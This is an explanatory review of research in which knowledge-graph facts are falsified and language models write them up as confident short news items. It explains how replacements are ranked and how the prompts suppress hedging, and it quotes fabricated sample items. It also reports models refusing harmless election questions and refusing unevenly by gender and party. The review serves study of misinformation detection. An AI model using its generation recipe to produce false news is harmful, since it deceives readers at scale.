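# False Knowledge-Graph Facts Written Up as News by Language Models: How It Works and Whether Readers Are Misled

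## Knowledge graphs, triples and why researchers write false news from them

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as people, cities, films or dates. Each link has a label that says how the two things are related. Wikidata is a large public example. Volunteers have edited it since 2012, it supplies data to some of the information boxes on Wikipedia, and it holds over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. Search engines such as Bing also use knowledge graphs.

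Each fact in the graph is called a triple because it has three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. "Paris is the capital of France" becomes (Paris, capital of, France). Facts about other capitals take the same form, so a program can find all the triples with the relation "capital of" and process them the same way. This uniformity also makes a fact easy to falsify. Replacing France with Italy gives (Paris, capital of, Italy), which has the same form as the true triples. A swapped fact is a triple in which someone has replaced one element, usually the object, to make the statement false.

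Changing a triple does not always make it false. Google had two founders, and a graph needs two triples to record them, (Google, founder, Larry Page) and (Google, founder, Sergey Brin). Replacing Page with Brin in the first triple produces the second, which is also true.

The Google triples come from GenWiki, one of the datasets described in *Factual and Edit-Sensitive Graph-to-Sequence Generation via Graph-Aware Adaptive Noising* (2026). GenWiki contains 680,000 pairs of small graphs and sentences, and it matches the two triples with a single sentence naming both founders. Researchers use such pairs to train programs that turn stored facts into readable prose, which is an ordinary task with many harmless uses. But the triples don't have to be true. A program that writes a fluent sentence about Paris and France will write an equally fluent one about Paris and Italy. *EventNarrative* (2021),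 which presents a dataset of event graphs paired with Wikipedia text, warns that fluent but fabricated text generated from a graph could be used for fake news.

Several groups of researchers have since produced such text deliberately. In the most direct case, *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs and LLMs for Structured Generation of Misinformation*, Nayab, Simoni and Rossolini (2025) swapped facts taken from an existing knowledge graph and had language models write each one up as a short, confident news item. The evidence is uneven on three separate questions: whether the items are false, whether readers believe them and whether anyone can detect them.

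The World Health Organization's *Disinformation and public health* (2024) defines misinformation as false information that people spread without intending to mislead, often because they believe it, and disinformation as false information that someone knowingly designs or spreads to deceive and cause harm. There is no consensus on these terms, according to Digital Watch's *Navigating disinformation*. Under the WHO's definitions, a false item that stays on a researcher's disk is neither. It would become disinformation if somebody published it to deceive, and misinformation once a reader who believed it passed it on. Nayab and colleagues call their output misinformation throughout and use "fake" and "incorrect" interchangeably.

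### Reasons for making false news on purpose

Building or testing a false-news detector requires examples already known to be true or false, and these are hard to collect. *Cross-document Misinformation Detection based on Event Graph Reasoning* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reviews the usual methods. Some researchers label articles by outlet, counting everything from an unreliable site as fake, but a detector trained on those labels may learn to recognise the style of certain sites rather than false content. Others use verdicts from fact-checking websites or recruit crowds of people to judge articles, which gives better labels but takes a lot of manual work. Researchers who create the falsehood themselves know the label before the article is written.

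The researcher also knows which parts of the text are false, which a fact-checker's verdict on a whole article rarely shows. Wu and colleagues recorded every change they made, so they could label individual events as false as well as the whole article. Their datasets average roughly three to four and a half false events per document.

Researchers who create their own false articles can also vary how much of each one is false. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Entity-Manipulated Text Using Factual Knowledge*, changed at most one, two or three names per news article and found that detectors did better the more names were changed. This would be hard to show with existing fake news, because those articles differ in too many ways at once.

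Researchers also use triples because they can produce a matching true item for each false one. Fake news in circulation differs from real news in topic, outlet, tone and length, and any of these could be why readers distrust it. A triple removes most of this difficulty, because the same model, following the same instructions, can write one item from the swapped fact and another, the paired true item, from the unaltered triple. If readers or detectors treat the two differently, the swapped element is the most likely cause, although the model may also have worded the rest of the two items differently.

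*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2024) gives another reason to generate false news, which is that labelling by hand does not scale. It has language models summarise trusted news articles while inserting chosen kinds of error, such as wrong quantities or false attributions. The resulting labels are "silver-standard", meaning they come from the procedure and no person confirms each one. They take less work than hand labels but are less certain, since a model can fail to insert the error or insert a different one.

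Falsehoods made this way may not resemble the ones people invent, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge about their own data. Their detector checks for contradictions between articles on the same event, which works because random swaps produce fakes that contradict the other coverage. Conspiracy theories written by people tend to be consistent with each other because their writers share the same biases or aims. It is therefore unclear how well a detector that succeeds on swapped facts would work on human propaganda.

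One worry is that the method would work just as well for someone who wants to deceive. For this reason, Wu and colleagues released their datasets and detector but withheld the code and trained files of the program that wrote the fakes. Nayab and colleagues warn in their introduction that automation could amplify misinformation attacks by producing credible-sounding falsehoods quickly and in volume.

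How much a knowledge graph would help a deceiver is debatable. Someone who wants to spread a particular lie about a candidate or a vaccine does not need a graph to find it. A graph is more useful to someone who wants many unrelated falsehoods and does not much care which, such as a researcher building a test set. It could also help someone trying to fill the web with errors, so misuse is still a concern, but more for falsehoods spread in bulk than for targeted lies.

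### From trained generators to general-purpose models

Researchers have been altering knowledge graphs and generating news from them since at least 2021, when Yi Fung and colleagues presented InfoSurgeon, a system built mainly to detect false news. *Fake News Detection through Graph-based Neural Networks*, a survey by Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2023), places InfoSurgeon among the methods that look for inconsistencies between a news item and outside knowledge. To get material for the detector, Fung's group trained a text generator to write an article from a knowledge graph, then gave it graphs they had altered. They swapped entities (the people, places and things in the graph), added relations and events, and replaced whole sections of a graph.

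Wu and colleagues adopted the procedure a year later and kept only the entity swap. They used software to extract a small graph from each real news article, with the article's people, places and events as points, instead of taking graphs from a database like Wikidata. They then replaced an entity that took part in a frequently mentioned event with an entity from another article on the same story, so that the two would be similar. A generator trained on the real articles wrote a complete new article from the altered graph.

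One of their examples starts from reports of drones armed with explosives that went off during a speech by Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The researchers replaced the explosive device with machine guns, and in the generated article Maduro blamed the explosion on "two machine guns". The replacement is a weapon and comes from related coverage, but machine guns do not normally explode. It is easy to find a substitute of the right general kind but harder to find one that also fits the sentence.

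Jawahar and colleagues, also in 2022, took a different approach and changed only the names in an article. They took news written by people, picked one or more of the people, organisations or locations in it at random, and replaced every occurrence with another name of the same type. Some replacements came from lists of very common or very rare names. They generated others with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, by giving it the article up to the name's first appearance and letting it continue. In a report on the investors in a start-up called PubNub, GPT-2 replaced "Relay Ventures" with "Samsung", which fits a list that already includes other device makers.

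Earlier detectors relied on style, because people who write falsehoods tend to choose their words differently. When a human journalist wrote the article and only one name is wrong, the style reveals almost nothing, and a detector needs information about the world. Jawahar and colleagues therefore used a knowledge graph to detect the altered articles rather than to make them.

General-purpose language models then removed the most laborious step, which was training a generator. Fung's and Wu's groups each had to do this before they could produce any articles, whereas a model of the ChatGPT generation can write news on request without special training. *"Merge Conflicts!"* (2023), a study of how outside information interferes with what a language model already knows, used such a model to write three or four sentences of news around a given false statement. In one sample, the longest river in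 France is called Yellow Elephant.

The change also weakened the safeguard that Wu and colleagues had relied on, which was withholding the generator they had built. Nayab and colleagues had no special generator to withhold, because they used a public knowledge graph and two models that anyone can download, Phi-4 and Llama-3-8B.

### The study by Nayab, Simoni and Rossolini

Nayab and colleagues presented a three-step procedure in a study dated May 2025 and published that year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Availability, Reliability and Security. First, they take a triple from the graph. Second, they replace its object with another from the same graph, chosen by a plausibility score that measures how similarly the two objects are used in the graph. Third, they give a language model the altered fact and a short description of the subject, and instruct it to write a news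 item of at most three sentences. The subject and relation stay the same, so the false item is easy to compare with the true one. The triples come from *WikiGraphs* (2021), a dataset that pairs each of 23,522 Wikipedia articles with a section of the graph in Freebase, an older public database that went offline in 2016. The researchers produced 14,450 false items from 25 categories of fact, and 1,540 true items from unaltered triples for comparison.

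Nayab and colleagues describe the use of knowledge graphs for making false information as "largely underexplored", and they cite neither InfoSurgeon nor Wu and colleagues. They do add something new, though less than that wording suggests. Their procedure needs only a ready-made graph and an off-the-shelf model, whereas the earlier groups built a new graph from each news article and trained their own model to write the text. They also rank the replacements by a score, which lets them choose a more or less plausible falsehood.

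Much of the output is not news in the usual sense. The categories the researchers single out include sports, travel, architecture, boats and fictional universes. They print items in full on two subjects, Anthony Trollope's nineteenth-century novel *The Vicar of Bullhampton* and the second season of the television series *House of Cards*. The first has the wrong publication date for an edition, and the second also has a wrong date. Few readers would be harmed by either error or have a reason to check it. Readers would have stronger prior beliefs and more at stake if the invented claim were about an election or a medicine, so results from one kind of item may not hold for the other.

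Most of the false items have no true counterpart written by the same model from the same triple. Phi-4 wrote all of the true items, so nothing that Llama-3-8B wrote has one. Phi-4 wrote at most two false items per triple, one with a high-scoring replacement and one with a low-scoring one. Even if every true item shares its triple with two of these, at most 3,080 of the 14,450 false items have such a counterpart. The study can compare false items with true items in general, but it is less suited to comparing each falsehood with its own true version, which was one of the attractions of starting from a triple.

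Later work has moved towards longer text that mixes true and false details. For *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,798 full-length fake articles, starting from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated. Many of the articles place a false detail among true ones. They argue that the most consequential AI-generated fake news has this form, and that older collections under-represent it because they are full of entirely false stories. A three-sentence item with one swapped object is a short version of the same form, since the model can draw on a true description of the subject for everything else.

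Nayab and colleagues say in their abstract that the output is "inherently challenging for humans to detect", but they recruited no readers to test this. The qualitative, human-level assessment they describe is their own discussion of the Trollope and *House of Cards* items, in which they explain why one date seems more convincing to them than another. They already knew which dates were false. Their measurements all concern language models labelling items real or fake, and a model's failure to spot an error is weak evidence about what a person would notice. Wu and colleagues did show their articles to thirteen people, but those were whole articles from a different generator.

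## How the replacement is chosen and what the plausibility score measures

Replacing part of a triple at random usually produces nonsense. A program that can replace France with anything in the graph may produce the claim that Paris is the capital of a novel or a football club. Earlier researchers dealt with this by picking a replacement of the same type, or one from coverage of the same story. Nayab and colleagues list candidates and rank them by plausibility score.

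### The selection rule

An object is a candidate if the graph pairs it with another subject under the same relation, but not with the subject of the true triple. When the relation is "genre", for example, every candidate is already the genre of something else in the graph, so novels and football clubs are excluded. The second condition is meant to keep the new statement false, but it can fail because the graph may be missing true facts.

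Nayab and colleagues give two different versions of that condition. Their text requires that the graph contain no link of any kind between the subject and the candidate, while their formula only rules out a link through the relation in question. The difference matters for an example in *KG-FPQ* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a large test of how easily false statements mislead language models. The example replaces New York City, where John Lennon died, with Liverpool, where he was born. The formula allows this swap but the text forbids it, because the graph already links Lennon to Liverpool. Someone who only half remembers Lennon's life might well accept Liverpool, so the stricter version excludes some of the most convincing errors.

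To score a candidate, Nayab and colleagues collect the subjects that have the true object under the relation, and the subjects that have the candidate. They then compute the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, a standard measure of overlap:

plausibility score = (number of subjects that have both objects) ÷ (number of subjects that have at least one of them)

The score is 0 if the sets have no subject in common and would be 1 if they were identical. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the "high plausibility" replacement, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the "low plausibility" replacement. Both labels are relative to the list, so the best candidate counts as high even if it scores only 0.02. The experiments compare only these two extremes.

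### A worked example

Suppose a graph contains five films. A and B have the genres drama and crime, C is drama and romance, D is crime, and E is a documentary. The true triple is (C, genre, drama), and the task is to find a false genre for C.

| Genre | Films that have it | Films shared with drama | Films in either set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama (the true object) | A, B, C | – | – | – |
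| Crime | A, B, D | A, B | A, B, C, D | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Documentary | E | none | A, B, C, E | 0/4 = 0 |
| Romance | C | – | – | Excluded, because C has it |

The high-plausibility falsehood is that C is a crime film, and the low-plausibility one is that C is a documentary. This ranking seems sensible because many dramas involve a crime, whereas a documentary is a different sort of film.

The score compares the two objects with each other and doesn't measure how well the new object suits the subject. In the example, crime gets 0.5 because of its overlap with drama, and the calculation uses nothing about film C except the list of genres it already has. Crime would get the same 0.5 as a replacement for drama in any other film, whether that film was a courtroom drama or a story for small children.

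The score also tends to be higher for objects that many subjects have. Suppose the true object is drama, in a larger graph with 1,000 dramas. The graph has 50 films noirs, all of them dramas, and 1,000 comedies, of which 200 are dramas. Film noir scores 50/1,000, or 0.05. Comedy scores 200/1,800, or about 0.11, because 1,800 films belong to at least one of the two genres. Film noir ranks lower because it is a small category, even though every film noir is a drama and only a fifth of the comedies are.

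More fundamentally, the overlap is high when the same subjects tend to have both objects, as many films are both drama and crime. This makes the score good at finding objects that go together, but it does not work at all when only one answer can be right. Many of the most natural errors are of this second kind, such as a wrong birthplace or year.

### When every candidate scores zero

If each subject has only one object for a relation, no subject can appear in two sets, so every candidate scores 0. In a graph of present-day capitals, for example, the only subject attached to France is Paris, the only one for Italy is Rome, and the only one for Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. These sets don't overlap, so "Paris is the capital of Italy" and "Paris is the capital of Mongolia" both score 0, even though a person would probably find one easier to believe than the other.

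The overlap is also empty when the true object belongs to this subject alone, even if the relation allows several objects. The set for the true object then contains only that subject, and no candidate's set can contain it because the selection rule has already excluded every object the subject has under the relation.

More generally, if n subjects have the true object, a candidate can share at most n − 1 of them, because it can never share the subject of the triple. At least n subjects have the true object, the candidate, or both, so the score cannot exceed (n − 1)/n. This limit is 2/3 in the film example, where n is 3, and 0 when n is 1.

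In all these cases, the highest and lowest scores are both 0 by definition, so the labels "high plausibility" and "low plausibility" carry no information. The choice of replacement depends on how the program breaks ties, which the formula does not specify.

Ties also occur at the low end of the scale, even when the score otherwise works. In a large graph, most genres share no films with any given genre, so hundreds of candidates may score 0. The low-plausibility replacement is then chosen arbitrarily from these candidates, some of which may be quite believable.

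The graph that Nayab and colleagues used makes such ties likely. *WikiGraphs* stores dates, names and descriptions as text. Its source, Freebase, often had several pieces of text for the same subject and relation, including misspelled titles for *The Simpsons*, and *WikiGraphs* kept only the most likely one. Each subject therefore has at most one date per relation, and any two dates should have a score of 0. Links between entities don't have this limit, so a film can still have several genres.

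How much this matters depends on how many of the 14,450 false items came from relations with a single value. The graphs in *WikiGraphs* tend to contain more pieces of text than entities, which suggests that the number could be large, but many of those pieces are names and descriptions that are poorly suited to swapping. The number of candidates also varies, because the most common of the dataset's 522 relations appears 163,722 times and the rarest appears once. A relation that appears once has no candidates, and one that appears a handful of times has very few, so its "high" candidate may be a poor one. Anyone with the graph could check how often the scores are tied by comparing the two scores in each pair of false items. Until someone does, a comparison of high and low items, such as how often model judges catch each kind, may include many pairs with tied scores.

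### The House of Cards dates

Nayab and colleagues also use dates to illustrate the difference between high and low plausibility. The second season of the American series *House of Cards* came out on 14 February 2014. The high-plausibility replacement is 30 September 1993, and the low-plausibility one is 18 February 2008. They find 1993 "especially convincing" because *House of Cards* began as a British miniseries in the early 1990s. They concede that 2008 is closer to the true date, but argue that it looks arbitrary because it has no such connection to the history of the series.

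If the formula and the published description of the graph both apply, the two dates should have the same score. A season of television has one starting date in the graph, so no season can appear under both 2014 and 1993, or under both 2014 and 2008. If the scores do tie, something other than the score must have determined which date got which label. Many programs return the first of several tied entries, whether they are looking for the highest or the lowest, and would have given the same date twice. The printed dates differ, so the researchers' program may have sorted the list and taken one date from each end, or used a version of the graph or the formula that differs from the published one. The tie is an inference from two documents, and only the code and data could confirm it.

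The researchers supplied the reason about the miniseries themselves when they looked at the output. The score is based only on the seasons attached to each date and includes nothing about British television or the origins of the series.

The connection is also loose, because neither the British *House of Cards* nor its sequel, *To Play the King*, started on 30 September 1993. The first started in November 1990 and the second in November 1993. The fifth season of *The Simpsons* did start on that date, which may be how it became a candidate, since every candidate has to be the starting date of some other season.

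It isn't clear that readers would agree with the ranking either. The researchers' preference for 1993 is an opinion about one example. Anyone who knows that the first season of the American series came out in February 2013 can reject both dates. Someone with only a rough idea of when the show was popular might find 2008 more believable, since it is six years too early and 1993 is more than twenty. A viewer who remembers the British version might find 1993 more believable.

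Their other printed example, the edition of Trollope's *The Vicar of Bullhampton*, has the same problem. The true date is 1988, the high-plausibility date is 2005 and the low-plausibility date is 1898. An edition has one publication date, so these scores should be tied as well. The ranking seems more reasonable here because 2005 is much closer to 1988, but there is nothing odd about an 1898 printing of a novel from 1870. The researchers object to the 1898 item because it announces a "previously unknown edition", a phrase the language model added. If readers doubted that item, the cause could be the story about a lost edition, and they might not have questioned the date in a plainer sentence.

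### Grading replacements by type and distance

Zhu and colleagues grade replacements in a way that doesn't depend on shared subjects. Their graph is a cleaned-up part of Wikidata in which every entity belongs to exactly one type, such as city or film. They took 14,860 true triples about art, people and places, and made six false versions of each by changing the object. The versions differ in three respects:

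- whether the new object is a neighbour of the subject, meaning that a path of at most five links connects them;
- whether it has the same type as the true object;
- for objects that are not neighbours, whether the graph uses them with the same relation as the true object.

John Lennon died in New York City. A false claim that he died in Liverpool should be hard to reject, because Liverpool is also a city and is a close neighbour of Lennon in the knowledge graph. A claim that he died in the *Mona Lisa* should be easy to reject, because the painting is neither a city nor a close neighbour.

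The researchers turned each false triple into questions and put them to language models. The simplest were yes-or-no questions, such as whether John Lennon died in Liverpool. The researchers first asked about the true fact, and asked about the false version only if the model got the true one right. That way, a wrong answer about the false version would not just mean the model had never learned the fact. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer. The table gives the average percentage of false versions that ten models correctly rejected.

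| New object | Art | People | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, same type | 69.8 | 63.0 | 75.1 |
| Neighbour, different type | 82.9 | 75.1 | 86.2 |
| Not a neighbour, same type | 78.1 | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| Not a neighbour, different type | 87.9 | 85.2 | 94.5 |
| Not a neighbour, same relation | 73.8 | 81.0 | 89.5 |
| Not a neighbour, different relation | 86.7 | 85.1 | 94.2 |

Neighbours of the same type were the hardest replacements for models to reject in all three subject areas. In the people category, even GPT-4, one of the strongest models in the test, rejected 78.3% of them, compared with 98.8% of replacements that were neither neighbours nor the same type. For most models, accuracy on the art questions also rose as the path between the subject and the new object got longer.

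These results partly support the procedure of Nayab and colleagues. Their list of candidates contains only objects that the graph uses with the same relation, which made replacements in the table harder to reject, by about 13 percentage points for art and 4 to 5 points for people and places. But the results also suggest that the procedure omits a useful factor, closeness to the subject, which made a difference of 8 to 13 points among replacements of the same type. The plausibility score does not measure closeness. Place of death has one value per person, so Liverpool would score 0, as would every other city. The stricter version of the selection rule would remove Liverpool from the list.

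It is less clear whether a shared type or a shared relation matters more. Among objects that were not neighbours, a shared relation was more confusing for art, and a shared type was more confusing for people and places. Zhu and colleagues' table of results supports this reading, although they state the reverse in their discussion.

The percentages need some caution, partly because some models tended to give the same answer whatever the question. Llama-2-13B, for example, answered yes to only 19.1% of the true questions about art, so its high scores for rejecting false ones partly reflect a tendency to answer no. Such a tendency should affect all six kinds of replacement similarly, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the percentages themselves. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Above all, the percentages describe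 only language models, since no people answered the questions in this comparison.

### Substitution by type alone

In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a simpler method on a much larger scale. To see what language models do when a text contradicts what they have learned, the researchers took 2,863,205 facts from Wikidata, covering its 100 most common relations. They replaced the object of each fact with another of the same type, without ranking the replacements by plausibility. A language model then wrote supporting text in the style of a news report, an encyclopedia entry or a book.

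A replacement of the same type can still produce an implausible claim. In one of the paper's examples, the original claim is that the actress Anne Hathaway received a Primetime Emmy Award, which honours American television. The replacement is the Hugo Award, which honours science fiction and fantasy. Both are awards, so the types match, but the new claim is strange for a film actress with no known career in science fiction writing.

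The score of Nayab and colleagues might do better here, because people can win several awards and so the sets of winners overlap. A Tony Award, for work in the theatre, would probably score higher than a Hugo because more Emmy winners have one, and it would be a more believable prize for an actress. But the score would not work on the facts that Su and colleagues extracted. They kept only one triple for each subject and relation to remove overlaps and contradictions, so each person in their data has one award and every replacement would score 0.

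Su and colleagues also found a way to make a claim more convincing without changing the replacement. In one version of the Hugo example, they described Anne Hathaway as an American writer instead of an American actress. The text then seemed to concern a different person with the same name, for whom a science fiction prize would be ordinary. Models gave up their original answers more often when the description was changed. When Llama-2-70B chose between its original answer and the false one, it kept the original in 9.45% of cases for the plain false claims and 3.73% for those with changed descriptions. The second figure is harder to interpret as a response to falsehood, since a claim about another Anne Hathaway isn't necessarily false.

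### Three meanings of "plausible"

In this research, "plausible" can mean that two objects appear in similar ways in the graph, that they are the same type of thing, or that a person would believe the resulting statement. Nayab and colleagues measure the first of these. Their list of candidates also nearly guarantees the second, because a relation such as "place of birth" takes only places. This is true of the low-plausibility items too, so even a "low" replacement is usually far more sensible than a random one.

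Neither property guarantees that a person will believe the statement. The Hugo Award is the right type but an odd prize for Anne Hathaway. Crime is similar in use to drama, but few parents would believe that a gentle film for toddlers was a crime film. A believable statement can also score 0, as would the claim that John Lennon died in Liverpool. Belief depends on what the reader already knows about the subject, which differs between readers and is not stored in the graph.

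Nayab and colleagues treat similar use in the graph as a sign that a replacement could pass "without triggering immediate suspicion". This is a reasonable hypothesis about readers, and research on human error gives some reason to expect that people overlook similar substitutes more easily, but the score alone can't confirm it. Researchers could test it directly with little effort. They could take relations with several values per subject, such as genre or award, choose pairs of replacements whose scores clearly differ, and ask people how likely each bare statement is to be true. If the answers followed the scores, that would suggest that "high plausibility" describes how believable readers find a replacement as well as how similarly it is used in the graph.

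Such a test should use bare statements, because a news item can make an unlikely replacement seem plausible. In the Hugo story from Su and colleagues, the news version generated by the language model supports the award with an invented debut science fiction novel by Hathaway, "Stellar Echoes", and invented praise from critics and a real prize-winning novelist. These details give a reader who would have dismissed the bare claim a reason to accept it.

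## How the model turns a false triple into a news item

After choosing a replacement, Nayab and colleagues give the altered triple to a language model and ask for a news item. They want a story around the triple, so their instructions allow the model to add material that the triple does not contain. Researchers who turn triples into sentences for ordinary purposes want the text to match the triples exactly. The instructions in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), for example, require the model to express every fact it receives and forbid it to infer or embellish anything.

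ChatGPT wrote up false triples about as well as true ones in a study by Axelsson and Skantze (2023), *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*. They took 70 small graphs about people from Wikidata, each with seven triples, and made a counterfactual copy of each by replacing its entities with others of the same type. ChatGPT then turned both versions into text. It stated 470 of the 490 counterfactual triples as given, compared with 471 of the 490 true ones. It left out slightly more of the counterfactual triples (8 against 2) and contradicted slightly fewer (12 against 17). Paid raters scored the counterfactual texts a little lower for coherence, with no significant difference in grammar.

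Better models now rarely leave out triples, at least when the triples are true. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compared two models on the same 110 graphs. The older T5-large left out at least one triple in 11 of its texts, and the recent Nemotron-3-Ultra did so in one.

Additions are a more persistent problem. Axelsson and Skantze found unsupported extra information in 10 of the 70 counterfactual texts and 12 of the 70 true ones. ChatGPT repeatedly added that the person was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent, which is a stock phrase from obituaries. It seems to have filled out the text with what such writing usually contains, and it could do the same with the stock phrases of news.

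### What the model receives

Nayab and colleagues give the model the role of a journalist at a large entertainment and culture outlet who writes short items on topics such as films, books, people and places. They supply the subject's name, its description from the graph, and the swapped fact. They tell the model that one fact is deliberately wrong and ask for a persuasive article of at most three sentences that presents it as true. The article must sound confident, give no hint that the information is incorrect, and use the description as background without copying it word for word.

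The researchers did not test the effect of removing any of these instructions, so we can only infer what each one contributes from its content and the few items they print.

The journalist role probably sets the style. A triple that gives the start date of a television season reads like a database entry, and in this role the model rewrites it as something a reader might find on an entertainment site. The role also creates a difficulty, because a news item usually needs a recent event. The publication date of an old edition is not news, so the model has to find a reason to mention it.

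The description surrounds the false detail with true ones. In the item that falsely dates the edition of *The Vicar of Bullhampton* to 2005, the author, period and general themes are correct, and someone who knows the novel would recognise them. But a description can also conflict with the false fact. If it gave the year a season of television came out, the model would have to leave the year out or contradict itself. Nayab and colleagues do not mention checking the descriptions for this.

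The rule against copying the description probably helps the background read as part of the story. It also makes a false item and its paired true item more likely to differ in wording as well as in the swapped fact.

Telling the model that the fact is wrong may stop it from correcting the error. A model that has learned when *House of Cards* came out might otherwise give the true date or point out the conflict. But Nayab and colleagues say that the same prompt can be applied to a correct triple, and they mention no change to its wording when they did so. If they made none, the model was told that a true fact was false, and may have written about it as if it were strange. The true items would then be a poor sample of how the model normally writes true news.

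The rules on tone and hints remove hedges such as "allegedly" or "according to unconfirmed reports", which give readers a reason to doubt a claim even if they know nothing about the subject. Without them, readers can spot a false claim only if they already know the fact, notice something odd or look it up.

The three-sentence limit leaves little in the item that could contradict the false fact. A longer article would need names, quotations and causes, each of which the model could get wrong. However, brevity could also help a careful reader, because a swapped fact, such as a wrong date, may be easier to notice among three sentences than among thirty.

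### Hedges in earlier output

A language model asked to write convincing news does not always state a false claim as fact. For *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023), Chen and Shu gave ChatGPT single sentences that fact-checkers had rated false and asked for a serious and convincing news story about each. One sentence claimed that Barack Obama was spending his retirement planning a coup. ChatGPT wrote that he had "allegedly" decided to do so, attributed the claim to rumours and "unverified reports", and noted that there was no conclusive proof. It also recommended "cautious skepticism" until evidence emerged, so parts of the story read more like a warning about the rumour than a report of it.

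ChatGPT wrote a very different story when given the same instructions and the claim that the US Department of Agriculture had approved slaughterhouses producing horse meat for people to eat. It stated the claim as fact and added that the decision followed months of assessments and consultations. It also included opponents who objected to the policy but did not question whether the approval had happened.

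The instructions were identical, so the difference must come from the claim or from chance. The claim seems the more likely cause, because the coup story accuses a real person of a serious crime, while the horse meat story describes a regulatory decision. Another of Chen and Shu's examples also supports this. When they asked ChatGPT to paraphrase a passage that stated the coup story as fact and to keep the content the same, it wrote that Obama had "allegedly been rumored" to be involved.

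These are single outputs from a model that is now old, but they suggest that the ban on hints matters more for some claims than for others. A wrong date for a reprinted novel accuses nobody, so Phi-4 might have written about it just as confidently without the ban. For a claim about a politician or a vaccine, the ban could make a large difference, or the model might hedge despite it. The two subjects that Nayab and colleagues print don't show which is true.

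### Six items by Phi-4

Nayab and colleagues print six items in full, all by Phi-4. Each subject has one true item and two false ones.

| Subject and date | Opening words | How the item accounts for the date |
|---|---|---|
| *The Vicar of Bullhampton*, 1988 (true) | "In a surprising twist" | A special reissue |
| *The Vicar of Bullhampton*, 2005 (false) | "In a delightful literary revival" | A new edition |
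| *The Vicar of Bullhampton*, 1898 (false) | "In a remarkable literary discovery" | A lost edition, now "unearthed" |
| *House of Cards*, 14 February 2014 (true) | "Netflix has officially announced" | A release on Valentine's Day |
| *House of Cards*, 30 September 1993 (false) | "In a surprising twist" | A return to the drama's "roots" |
| *House of Cards*, 18 February 2008 (false) | "In a surprising twist" | A "bold departure" from the previous season's timeline |

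The six items follow nearly the same plan. Each has three sentences. The first includes the date, the second gives some account of the contents, and the third usually describes how people have received the book or the season. All four false items and one of the two true ones open with "In a" followed by an adjective and a dramatic noun.

The phrase "In a surprising twist" does not by itself show that an item is false, since Phi-4 used it to introduce the true fact about Trollope. It is an odd choice there, because a 1988 reprint of a Victorian novel is not surprising. Phi-4 may simply use the phrase often when writing entertainment news. The phrase may also be a side effect of telling the model that the fact is wrong, if the researchers kept that statement in the instructions for true items.

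The date seems to affect how much the model invents. For 1988 and 2005, Phi-4 invented only a reissue, a routine event in publishing. For 1898, it invented a much larger story, in which a forgotten edition is discovered and scholars wait to examine it. The discovery gives a news item a reason to mention an edition more than a century old.

The *House of Cards* items explain their dates less successfully. The 2008 item describes the early date as a departure from the previous season's timeline, which does not explain how a second season could come out five years before the first. The 1993 item treats the date as when the season's story begins, so its claim no longer matches the triple, which gives a release date. Both explanations are vague, but they present the date as unexpected. A reader might take that as a warning, or accept the explanation and stop wondering about the date.

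Some of the true-sounding background also fits the false dates badly. The 2008 item describes viewers watching the whole season at once on its release, which became common only years later, when streaming services began to release full seasons. Only the true item names Netflix. Leaving it out of the false items avoids an obvious conflict with 1993, but two items are too few to show that the model left it out because of the date.

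Several items report reactions that nothing in the triple supports. In the 2005 item, enthusiasts and scholars celebrate the reissue, and in the 1898 item, they are eager to study the find. At least the 1898 reaction looks invented, because a description of the novel is unlikely to mention the reception of a discovery that never happened. The critics' praise for the darker tone of the *House of Cards* season may instead come from the description that the model received, since it appears in all three items, including the true one. All three also contain the exact phrase "entitlement reform and cyberespionage", which suggests that the model kept some phrases from the description despite the rule against copying it.

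The true items also contain doubtful additions. In the *House of Cards* item with the correct date, critics have "already" praised a season whose release Netflix has only just announced. The true Trollope item goes well beyond the publication date, describing a "special" edition that aims to bring the novel to a new generation. Nayab and colleagues label these items real because the triple is true, but the label applies only to that fact, not to the rest of the text.

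If false items contain dramatic openings and invented events more often than true ones, a reader or model judge could tell them apart without knowing the facts. Someone who rejects a true item may have a good reason if it, too, contains invented details. Six items chosen by the researchers cannot show how common either problem is, and Llama-3-8B wrote none of them. Anyone who has the text of the whole collection could easily count the stock openings.

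### Whether models refuse

Nayab and colleagues told Phi-4 and Llama-3-8B that the information was false, but do not report how often the models refused to write an item. Other researchers have measured compliance directly, mostly with claims that could do more harm than a wrong publication date.

The largest earlier study is *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 2,200 requests for material that could serve a disinformation campaign in the United Kingdom, and gave them to 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. Half of the requests were about voting (for example, a false change of polling date in a particular town), and half were about 50 real Members of Parliament (for example, an accusation of misusing campaign funds). Each request was for a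 short social media profile, a post, a reply or the first two sentences of a news article. Only 400 were for news, but the news openings are close in length to the items by Nayab and colleagues.

Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorted the responses into four classes:

- compliance;
- an explicit refusal;
- a "soft" refusal, which avoids the request without openly declining it;
- incoherent text.

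On a sample of 100 responses that the researchers had labelled by hand, it was 96% accurate for explicit refusals.

The models explicitly refused 12.4% of requests about Members of Parliament and 6.8% of those about voting. Only three models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, refused more than 10% of the requests in either group. Soft refusals were more common, at 17.5% and 21.4%, but the five oldest models produced most of the soft refusals and incoherent responses. Some of these responses may reflect a lack of ability more than caution.

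Models that refused more requests did not always judge them better. Williams and colleagues also asked 50 harmless questions about elections, and Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of these too. The three models that refused most often were more likely to refuse when the claim was about a woman than a man, and when it was about a Labour politician than a Conservative one, although the subject's gender and party have no bearing on whether a claim is true.

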